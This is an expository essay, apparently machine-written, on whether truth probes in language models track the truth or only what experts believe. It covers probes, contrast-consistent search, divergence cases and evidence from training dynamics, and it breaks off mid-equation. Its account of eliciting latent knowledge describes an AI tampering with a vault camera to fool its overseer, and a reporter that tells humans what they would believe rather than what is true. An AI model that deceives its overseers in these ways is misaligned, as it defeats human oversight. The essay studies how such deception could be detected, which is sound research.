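# Cases where truth and expert belief diverge, as tests of what language models represent as true

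## Language models, their training text and the question of what they represent as true

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a given text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, most of it by people, and it can then answer questions, write programs and hold conversations. Since about 2022, researchers have found patterns in the internal numbers of these networks that separate true statements from false ones. They want to use these patterns to check a model's answers, especially those that no person can check.

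A language model learns nearly everything from text, and on most subjects what the best-informed people write matches the truth. An internal signal that seems to track truth could therefore be tracking expert belief. The two differ only in unusual cases, so those cases are the natural test of which one the signal tracks.

### Text prediction and the training cutoff

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each point in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then changes the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true. Training does reward knowledge, because a network that has learned where Paris is will predict atlases and travel guides better than one that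 has not. But it also rewards imitating common misconceptions, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. The model has no record of anything later. The AI company Anthropic explains this limit to its users in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*.

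In practice, a model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, though the training data run to July 2025. Some developers give a separate date for post-training, the later rounds that turn a text predictor into an assistant. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data end in September 2025 and its post-training data end in May 2026.

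*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly measured where models' knowledge ends by asking each model 200 multiple-choice questions per calendar month about financial facts first made public that month. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 started to fall with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only with facts from June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached its low level in June 2026, about four months after its stated cutoff. The decline is probably slow in part because people keep writing about events long after they happen, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. The safe bound on what a model could have learned is its release date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues, since most developers do not change the weights of a released version.

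### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each one, so its state at one token and one layer is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the study of activations to brain imaging, where neuroscientists train classifiers to decode from a scan what a person's brain represents. Researchers can read every activation exactly, which they cannot do for brain activity with a scan.

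A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from activations. To build one, a researcher collects statements, labels each as true or false, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at the final token, where the model has taken in the whole sentence. Write *h* for those activations after subtracting their average. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h),

where *w* is a list of weights, one per activation, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* so that p comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define the vector *w* as the truth direction: the line through the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

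The early versions date from 2022 and 2023. Azaria and Mitchell, whose method *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on a sixth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler method, taking the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as the direction. Their statements were simple, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (both false). In the larger Llama 2 models, a probe fitted only to comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Adding the direction to the activations of false translations in the 13-billion-parameter model moved the model's true-or-false output about 85% of the way to its output for true ones.

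Such a probe might be detecting how probable a sentence is as text, rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with statements of the form "the Spanish word X does not mean Y", among which true ones are usually less probable (the correlation was −0.89). Probes for truth still worked on these statements, while probes for probability did worse than chance. A probe might also be responding to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to the words of the city statements scores 0.50, which is chance, on those negated translations, where the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

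A probe might also learn the task from its labels and reveal nothing about the model, a caution that *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, probes on the randomized model scored between 0.50 and 0.58 and probes on the real model scored 1.0, so the pattern comes from training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way training can produce it. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, separating true from false helps a network predict what comes next.

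Poulis and colleagues found limits to this pattern in four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes were almost perfect on simple facts about cities from early layers on. But an early-layer probe fitted to plain statements classified the negated versions almost exactly backwards, and this error disappeared only in the middle layers. True and false statements were less clearly separated when the model had to count how many of five listed cities are in Germany, or chain several arithmetic operations. The direction separating true from false also shifted when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. The weaker results on counting and arithmetic matter for any case in which a model must work out an answer rather than recall it.

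Unlike these probes, contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Since one version must be true and the other false, the method looks for a direction in the activations that gives them opposite values. It does this by minimising (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over many questions, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the "yes" and "no" versions. The first term pushes the two to add up to one, and the second rules out the empty solution in which everything gets 0.5. The researcher has to work out separately which end of the direction means "true". Across ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe with labels.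 Later results have been mixed. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem got 99% on statements about cities but 54% on a test of whether one sentence implies another, and on several datasets the result depended on the random starting point. A newer label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scores 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, against 63.0% for contrast-consistent search.

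### Truth or expert belief

A good probe marks the statement "water boils at a lower temperature at altitude" as true, and this has two possible explanations. The model may carry a truth variable, an internal signal that holds its own best estimate of whether a statement is true. Or it may carry a source variable, which holds its estimate of what the best-informed writer would say about the statement. (The best-informed writer is the most reliable human author on a question at a stated date, with the evidence available then.) Because the statement is true and physicists have written it, both variables would take a high value, so the probe's reading fits either explanation.

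If truth and expert belief agree on every statement in the training set, adding more statements of the same kind does not help to separate them. The labels are identical under both descriptions, so a direction that fits one fits the other equally well. The labels come from informed people. Marks and Tegmark took the locations of their cities from a geographical database, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand. They acknowledged that they could not tell truth from "commonly believed", and they listed "statements which educated people believe" among the notions they had not tried to separate from truth. Probes of this type are still in use. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted probes to 1,600 statements of the same kind and conceded that the probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear,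 instead of belief.

Contrast-consistent search uses no human labels, but its consistency test still does not distinguish truth from expert belief. A well-informed writer who accepts a statement rejects its negation, so expert belief satisfies this test just as truth does.

Truth is easier to distinguish from popular belief than from expert belief. Experts have corrected many common misconceptions in print, so a researcher can test whether a signal matches the misconception or the correction. But a signal that matches the correction also matches expert belief, so this test can't show whether it tracks truth or what experts believe.

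### Where the question came from

Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this question slightly before these probes were developed, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks sequences whose predicted video looks good to a human. Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to represent the tampering internally to predict the video correctly, but the human would see only a diamond on its pedestal.

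The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. The training questions have to be easy ones, where humans are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's own picture of what is happening in the vault and puts it into human terms.
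- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and answers with that.

The person watching the video is right on every training question, so the two reporters give the same answers and training does not favor either one. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the viewer. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still introduces the problem with the same two terms.

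A probe that reads a truth variable resembles the direct translator, and a probe that reads a source variable resembles the human simulator. In the vault, the reporter's training might or might not create a human simulator. A language model is a harder case because it was trained mostly to predict what people write, so it probably already has some machinery for simulating human writers before any researcher fits a probe.

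Collin Burns discussed this problem in a 2022 essay accompanying his paper on contrast-consistent search. He guessed that the language models of the time only had features corresponding very roughly to what a human would say is true. He expected much stronger models to also represent what is actually true, but he did not claim that his method could yet tell the two apart. His guess was not based on an experiment and concerned models of GPT-3's generation, so it doesn't settle the question for the models of 2026.

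Testing what a language model represents as true requires divergence cases, which are statements where the truth differs from what the best-informed writer believes, or where that writer has no answer. The candidates fall into three kinds, though not all of them make a fair test.

- Events after the training cutoff are things that no writer in the training data could have reported, such as the outcome of an interest-rate meeting held the following year.
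- An overturned consensus is a claim that most experts accepted at one time and most later rejected because of new evidence, like the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which Sturgeon and colleagues use as an example.
- A model-derived inference is a conclusion that a model can compute from what it has learned although no author has stated it, for instance one that follows from two findings in distant fields that nobody has put side by side.

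## When a case can tell truth from expert belief

A statement that experts get wrong can test whether a probe on a language model follows truth or expert belief, but only if the model had some way to be more accurate than the experts. In that case, a probe that marks the statement as false while experts accept it seems to follow the truth. Many such statements don't meet this condition, and identifying the ones that do requires three quantities.

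### Truth, the expert's answer and the model's own estimate

For any statement, let

- T be its truth: 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false;
- S be the model's estimate of what the best-informed writer would say, expressed as the probability that this writer would give the statement;
- M be the model's own estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

T is a fact about the world, while S and M (if a model has them) are numbers inside the model. A source variable holds S and a truth variable holds M. Even a perfect probe for a truth variable therefore measures M, so it will be wrong about T wherever the model is mistaken.

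Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw nearly the same distinction in a formal setting. They call an AI's answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the answer the AI considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator believes, generalizes the human simulator from the diamond vault. In their example, an AI learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, and the simulator errs only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator even when the labels are perfect, if the evaluator errs anywhere outside the training data and training does not favor one equally capable system over another.

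A statement where T differs from S can show whether a probe follows expert belief only if the model's own estimate, M, also differs from S. Suppose a model's training text ends in June, when the best economists give a 30% chance to an interest-rate cut in December, and the central bank does cut. For the statement "the bank cut rates in December", T is 1 and S is 0.3. The model has read what the economists read and has no better method than theirs, so M is also 0.3. If a probe gives a low reading, a researcher who compares only T with S will conclude that it follows expert belief, but a probe for the model's own estimate would have given the same reading.

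M departs from S only when the model has information of its own to add. *Local Trust* illustrates this with a weather forecaster, Alice, who clearly forecasts better than we do. If she forecasts 75%, we may still do best to settle on 70%, because our own information deserves some weight. Someone with no information of their own should copy her number, and an observer could not then tell their opinion from hers.

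Friedl and colleagues describe two ways of knowing more than an expert. One is to have more evidence. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. The other is to draw better conclusions from the same evidence. A drone's operator may receive the same laser measurements as the AI on board and be unable to interpret them, while the AI works out the shapes of nearby objects. A model trained only on text cannot make its own observations. It may have been trained on more text than any single writer has read, or on text written later, but any other advantage has to come from inference.

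A case separates a truth variable from a source variable when M and S differ. T matters because a researcher can often look it up but cannot look up M. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) write in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, "as opposed to what we think we know". Researchers therefore have to use T in place of M, which is reasonable only where the model was in a position to get the answer right.

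### Five conditions for a useful case

A case can help to decide between the two variables if it meets five conditions:

1. T differs from S.
2. The model has grounds for M to follow T.
3. The model can also represent S.
4. The experimenter knows T.
5. No surface feature of the wording gives the answer away.

**T differs from S.** T can differ from S without flatly contradicting it. Where experts have no answer, S should be near 0.5, while a model that can work out the answer would have an M near 0 or 1. Ordinary test sets contain few statements that experts get wrong or have no answer to. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) listed properties that a probe could pick up in place of truth and still score well, including "commonly believed", "asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Scientific acceptance is the hardest of these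 to rule out because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a usable test set needs well-settled, unambiguous claims, and those are the claims that scientists accept.

**The model has grounds for M to follow T.** This is probably the hardest condition to check. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label it false, but the name Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. Most probes can output only "true" or "false", so they will assign one of these labels anyway. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and a standard two-way probe confidently classified statements like these as true or false. They then trained a probe with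 a third label, "neither", and across 16 open models they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from those for true and false. Such a probe could help a researcher set aside statements about which the model has no information. It may not help with the interest-rate cut, because there the model does have information, but it is the same information the economists have.

Another approach is to ask the model. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put each question to the model five times in its ordinary assistant role and dropped the questions it got wrong. On a divergence case, a consistently right answer is good evidence that the model has grounds for it, because copying the expert would have produced the wrong one. A wrong answer is ambiguous, because the model may lack grounds for the right answer, or it may represent the right answer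 internally but output the expert's. The filter discards both kinds of case, including the second kind, which people hoped to find with probes.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered judging a model's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given its evidence, even if they are false. That standard would fit this condition better, but they preferred accuracy, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test. They allowed that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially curated text. It is still hard to test in divergence cases, because someone has to judge what a capable reader of the training text ought to conclude.

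**The model can also represent S.** If it can't, S can't explain the probe's output, and the case doesn't test truth against S. For example, a model that has read no eighteenth-century chemistry could not estimate what the chemists of 1770 would say. If a probe on that model marks "burning releases phlogiston" as false, the result is no evidence against a source variable for those chemists. A researcher can check by asking the model what the chemists believed. A correct answer shows that the model can compute S when prompted, but not that it does so whenever it reads a statement about burning.

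**The experimenter knows T.** Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict its labels, whether or not those labels are correct. They therefore exclude disputed claims, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. This requirement is harder to meet when T must also differ from S. To know that the best experts of some date were wrong, the experimenter needs something those experts lacked, such as a later observation or a proof. A truth that nobody could ever establish therefore can't be used as a test case.

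**No surface feature reveals the answer.** *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone reveals the correct answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A simple classifier using six features of the answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges, told correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. Negation contributed the most, because people usually correct a misconception by denying it. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Overturned science has the same problem, since the true statement is often a denial, such as "there is no aether", while the false one describes what the aether does.

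Probes pick up on features like this. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter model using statements that contained few negations. At the model's last layer, accuracy was 82.6% on scientific facts but 40.8% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing.

Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by deleting the question pairs that leaked most, which brought the six-feature classifier close to chance and left 476 of the 790 pairs. Divergence cases are too scarce to lose 40% of them this way, so it makes more sense to write them in balanced form from the start. One way is to cross what is true today with what a historical figure would have accepted and include all four combinations, as Sturgeon and colleagues did in their statement sets. There are also giveaways besides wording. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes follow other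 properties that usually accompany truth, such as how likely the model is to produce an answer or whether the answer obeys instructions.

### What ten cases can show that a thousand cannot

If truth and expert belief agree on 980 of 1,000 statements, then with correct labels a probe that tracks truth perfectly scores 100%, and one that tracks expert belief perfectly scores 98%. Real probes make errors, which easily hide a difference of two points. A probe that scores 93% might be tracking truth with a 7% error rate or expert belief with an error rate of about 5%, and the researcher doesn't know the error rate in advance. If the experts also supplied the labels, the 20 statements they get wrong are mislabeled, so the probe that tracks expert belief scores 100% and the one that tracks truth scores 98%.

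Now take 10 divergence cases that meet all five conditions. Suppose that a probe reading a truth variable would side with the truth 80% of the time, which allows for some mistakes by the model and some noise in the probe. Suppose that a probe reading a source variable would side with the truth only 20% of the time. The probe under test sides with the truth in eight cases and with the experts in two. To see how strongly this favors the truth variable, divide the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other:

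(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = (0.8 / 0.2)⁶ = 4⁶ = 4,096.

This number, the likelihood ratio, multiplies whatever odds a person started with. After ten good cases, someone who initially thought a source variable 100 times as likely as a truth variable should favor the truth variable by about 41 to 1, a shift that even a thousand ordinary statements could not justify.

The calculation depends heavily on the model having grounds for its answers. Suppose it has grounds for only half of the ten answers and otherwise follows the expert. A truth variable would then match the truth 80% of the time on one half and 20% on the other, or 50% overall. The ratio for eight matches falls to 0.5¹⁰ / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²), which is about 600, and a truth variable with a 50% rate would produce eight or more matches only about one time in 18. The most likely result is five matches, which gives a ratio of only about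 9. If the model has grounds for none of the answers, M equals S throughout and the ratio is 1, whatever the result.

| Share of answers the model knows | How often a truth variable sides with truth | Ratio if 8 of 10 side with truth | Ratio if 5 of 10 do | Ratio if 2 of 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 4,096 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4,096 |
| Half | 50% | about 600 to 1 | about 9 to 1 | about 1 to 7 |
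| None | 20% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The last column shows how overestimating what a model is in a position to know can mislead a researcher. A researcher who sees two results that side with the truth, and assumes that the model knew all ten answers, will report odds of 4,096 to 1 in favor of a source variable, which looks like near-proof that the model only tracks experts. If the model in fact knew none of the answers, the experiment had no bearing on the question.

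The ratio also assumes that the ten cases are independent and that there are only two hypotheses to compare. If all ten cases follow from one scientific discovery, the model may get them all right or all wrong together, and the ten could provide little more evidence than a single case, which gives 4 to 1. If surface features gave away the answers as badly as they do in TruthfulQA, a probe that picked up only negation and length could agree with the truth about 69% of the time. Agreeing with the truth in eight of ten cases would then favor a truth variable over that probe by only about 1.4 to 1.

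### Which expert?

S depends on whose opinion the model is estimating, and a case that separates truth from one source may fail to separate it from a better-informed one. Four sources, each more idealised than the last, cover the range:

- The typical writer repeats common misconceptions.
- The best-informed writer at the training cutoff has dropped those misconceptions and believes what the evidence of that date supports.
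- The best-informed writer of a later date also knows what has happened and what people have discovered since.
- An ideal reasoner with all the evidence draws every conclusion that the evidence supports.

TruthfulQA separates truth from what the typical writer would say, but not from what writers further down the list would say. Events after the cutoff also separate truth from what the best-informed writer at the cutoff would say, because that writer could only guess at them. The later writer can read the result in a newspaper. A model might well carry an estimate of what that later writer would say, since training text often comes with a date and a prompt can include a future one. But to estimate what the newspapers will report about the December meeting, a model has to estimate what the bank will do. The two estimates will be almost the same, so these events cannot separate M from a source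 variable for later writers.

An overturned consensus tests different things depending on whether the correction appeared before or after the model's training cutoff. If it appeared before, the best-informed writer at the cutoff already accepts it. The case then separates truth from what experts believed in an earlier century, but a source variable for present-day experts would still pass the test perfectly. If the correction appeared after the cutoff, the case separates truth from what the best-informed writer at the cutoff believed, but not from what a later writer who knows about the correction believes.

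For model-derived inferences, S depends on what "would say" means. An expert given the findings behind such an inference might reach the conclusion in an afternoon, and then S would match T. To keep S well defined, the best-informed writer must answer from what they believed on the stated date, without doing new research. On that reading, these cases separate the truth from what the best-informed writer would say at the cutoff. Once someone publishes the inference, later writers agree with the truth.

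No experiment can separate truth from what an ideal reasoner would believe. On some accounts of truth, the two agree by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) describes a proposal by the American philosopher C.S. Peirce that true beliefs are those people will accept "at the end of inquiry". Someone who rejects this may hold that certain facts lie beyond all possible evidence, but no experimenter could know T for those facts. This matters little in practice, because a signal that matched the ideal reasoner would be as good as truth for checking an AI's answers. The worry about expert belief is about sources that can be wrong in ways people later discover.

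### A grid for the candidate cases

The three kinds of divergence case can be divided further by what the model has read and what experts expected. When a consensus has been overturned, the model may or may not have read the correction. When a conclusion is derivable, experts may have had no view on it or may have expected the opposite. Mistakes that the best experts still make need their own row, because nobody has published the correction yet. A weak result in any one cell limits how good a test that case type can be. The cells are blank here because filling them takes evidence about each type.

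| Type of case | T differs from S | Model has grounds for M to follow T | Model can represent S | Experimenter knows T | Wording gives nothing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | | | | | |
| Overturned consensus, model has read the correction | | | | | |
| Overturned consensus, model trained only on earlier text | | | | | |
| Derivable conclusion, no author has stated an answer | | | | | |
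| Derivable conclusion, experts expected the opposite | | | | | |
| Error that experts still hold | | | | | |

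## Whether predicting text gives a model reason to track truth beyond expert belief

A language model may need nothing beyond a source variable, because training rewards it for predicting what people write, and people mostly write what they believe. Spelled out, the sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The truth about a question affects text only through what writers observe and come to believe.
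2. So for a predictor that already has the writers' beliefs, the truth adds nothing to the prediction of what they write.
3. Training keeps only what helps to predict text.
4. Training therefore gives a model no reason to hold a truth variable distinct from a source variable.

Someone who wants to predict the next sentence of a physics textbook from 1880 needs to know what physicists then believed about the aether. Whether the aether exists makes no further difference. If X is the text, B is everything its writers believed and T is the truth, the claim is that

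P(X | B, T) = P(X | B).

Statisticians say that B "screens off" T from X.

This argument is narrower than the older objection that a system which only predicts words cannot be sensitive to truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann find that objection in the work of Emily Bender, Murray Shanahan and others, and reject it, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model to an investor, who may care only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about firms to make one. Telling true from false could likewise be a good way to predict the next word. They do not conclude that models must track truth, because in some settings accurate beliefs bring little advantage, or forming beliefs at all is not worthwhile. They regard the question as largely empirical.

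The investor comparison works less well against the screening-off argument. An investor's profit depends on how firms perform, while a model's training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) depends on what people wrote. A model is more like someone who bets on what analysts will say about a firm. This person might still study the firm, but only because the analysts' opinions are hidden.

### Truth as a common cause of many reports

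A language model sees only some of what some writers wrote, so it never has all of B, the analysts' opinions, and has to infer the rest. When the next writer's belief is missing, the truth can help predict it, because the truth is one of the causes of that belief.

Suppose five people each observe whether a statement is true. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing else favors either answer. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

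10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, although no observer is right more than 70% of the time. The five reports also help predict a sixth observer's answer, which could otherwise be predicted no better than chance.

| How the five split | How often this happens | Chance the majority is right | Chance a sixth observer agrees with the majority |
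|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% | 58% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% | 67% |
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% | 69% |

The third column follows from the second. If M is again the estimated probability that the statement is true, the chance that the sixth observer affirms it is 0.7M + 0.3(1 − M), or 0.3 + 0.4M. A predictor could learn this chance directly, without representing M. But real writers differ in reliability, so representing M can save storage. To predict 100 writers on 1,000 questions, a model could store 100,000 separate expectations, or it could store one truth estimate per question and one reliability per writer, for a total of 1,100 numbers. Training does not guarantee the compact scheme, but a network's limited capacity gives some reason to expect it.

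The same formula implies that when all the writers are equally reliable, M is a linear function of the expected report, so anyone who fits a linear probe for one has also fitted one for the other. The two can be distinguished only across writers or topics that differ in reliability. M also has no advantage over a writer who has read and counted all five reports, so it goes beyond the best-informed writer only where nobody has pooled the evidence.

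### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose the five observers all copied their answers from one handbook, which is right 70% of the time. They always agree, so their majority is also right only 70% of the time, and a sixth person who copies from the same handbook will always agree with them. The handbook is now the compact common cause of their answers. A model that stores its contents predicts those answers perfectly, and knowing the truth would not improve its predictions.

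Text can reveal that the reports share a source, because independent observers of this kind would agree unanimously on only 17% of questions, while the handbook's readers agree on all of them. But text from these readers cannot reveal which of the handbook's answers are wrong, because they would have written the same words whether an answer was right or not. The same is true of errors that all of today's experts share, unless other evidence bears on them.

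Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly compared independent and shared errors. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, each wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

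He measured preference as the probability a model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the single false rule. The second figure was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed at about 55 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against the false rule.

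The nine-point preference is real but modest, and a common way of measuring it makes it look much larger. When the correct solution is compared with a single wrong one, the model gives the correct one higher probability 87.4% of the time, partly because it spreads its probability for errors over many possible errors, leaving each with a small share. Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer truth because it compresses better, but he withdrew the experiments offered as evidence after controls showed that they measured the same spreading.

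When the errors were consistent, their frequency strongly affected which answers the models preferred. When the false rule was behind 60% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it was behind 80%, they preferred it in 90%. The models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which Krestnikov had replaced names throughout by a fixed scheme, such as "Japan" for every "France".

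Correct arithmetic is a consistent rule, so these models seem to have favored a consistent pattern over noise, but neither of two consistent patterns over the other. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. It lost to the correct solutions (55.6% to 44.4%), and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The models were also tiny and had no knowledge of the world to check a rule against. A large model that has learned arithmetic from many other sources might well reject a false rule that these models could not, but it would be relying on those sources.

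### Models that outperform the people they imitate

Averaging out independent errors can make a model better than any of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in chess in *Transcendence*. They used about a billion human games from the website Lichess to train models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move from the written record alone. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

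The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks its output. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, plain imitation could not have done this. A perfect imitator of *k* equally represented experts reproduces the average of their behavior, so its expected score is

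(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a vote. If weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good move, the good move wins. The gain came mainly from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions.

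The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were less diverse, and they found less variety of moves in the positions they could compare. Random lapses may explain the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000, so stronger players probably share more of their errors. The same may be true of experts in general, and if so, voting will help least among the strongest experts, where it would be most useful.

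In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it, and trained the small model GPT-2 on the paragraphs. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 gave various wrong ones.

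Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. A model can still beat every individual if people write more about what they know. Lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do, so the most common answer to a legal question is more likely to be a lawyer's. In simulations where each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, the model could reach high accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields. This advantage over each individual writer comes from following the right writer on each topic, which a source variable would also let a model do.

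Neither experiment shows that the model has an internal variable for truth. GPT-2 could reach 80% by storing how often each answer occurs and picking the most frequent one, and the chess models could do the same with moves. The experiments do show that a body of text can contain more truth than any one of its authors knew, and that a model can retain enough of that truth for a simple rule to recover it. Zhang and colleagues say their models show evidence of removing errors but not of novel reasoning.

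### Text that does not pass through anyone's beliefs

Some text does not depend on a writer's opinion. A weather station's log contains temperatures that perhaps no one has ever read. A program's output contains whatever number the computer produced, even if the programmer expected another. A model has to do some version of the calculation to predict that number, because no one's belief determined it.

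Such data can also give a model a use for facts that the data never mention. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports do not record sunshine, but sunshine influences the other measurements, so estimating whether the sun was shining can help the AI predict one reading from the rest. Similarly, correctly estimating a hidden cause could help a model predict the scientific data in its training set, even if scientists have misidentified that cause.

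Later corrections can give a model some reason to track truth beyond expert belief. An experiment published in 2015 may refute a claim that most experts accepted in 2005. Knowing that the claim is false helps to predict the 2015 paper, though not what experts wrote in 2005, given their beliefs at the time. A model that can judge which older claims are weak therefore has some advantage in predicting newer text. By the end of training, though, the model has usually been trained on the correction too, and can simply repeat it.

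These routes weaken the premise that truth reaches text only through belief, but they do not remove the problem of shared error. If every thermometer in a network reads two degrees too high, a model trained on the logs will learn the readings, not the temperatures. These routes help mainly because instruments and people tend to err for different reasons. Where both bear on one question, their errors are more independent, and a disagreement between them is evidence that one is wrong. It is hard to say how much of a typical training set consists of such material, or how many disputed questions it bears on. There is probably little of it for most statements that people would like to check with a probe.

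### What training has reason to keep

Truth can also help prediction if true and false statements cluster in text, as Ravfogel and colleagues proposed. They checked for such clustering in news articles where annotators had labeled about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

They worked out how much a model can gain from this in a simplified setting. Each training example contains two claims, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. A model that can tell from the first claim which kind of example it is reading will predict the second better. If there are very many possible answers, it saves

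H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

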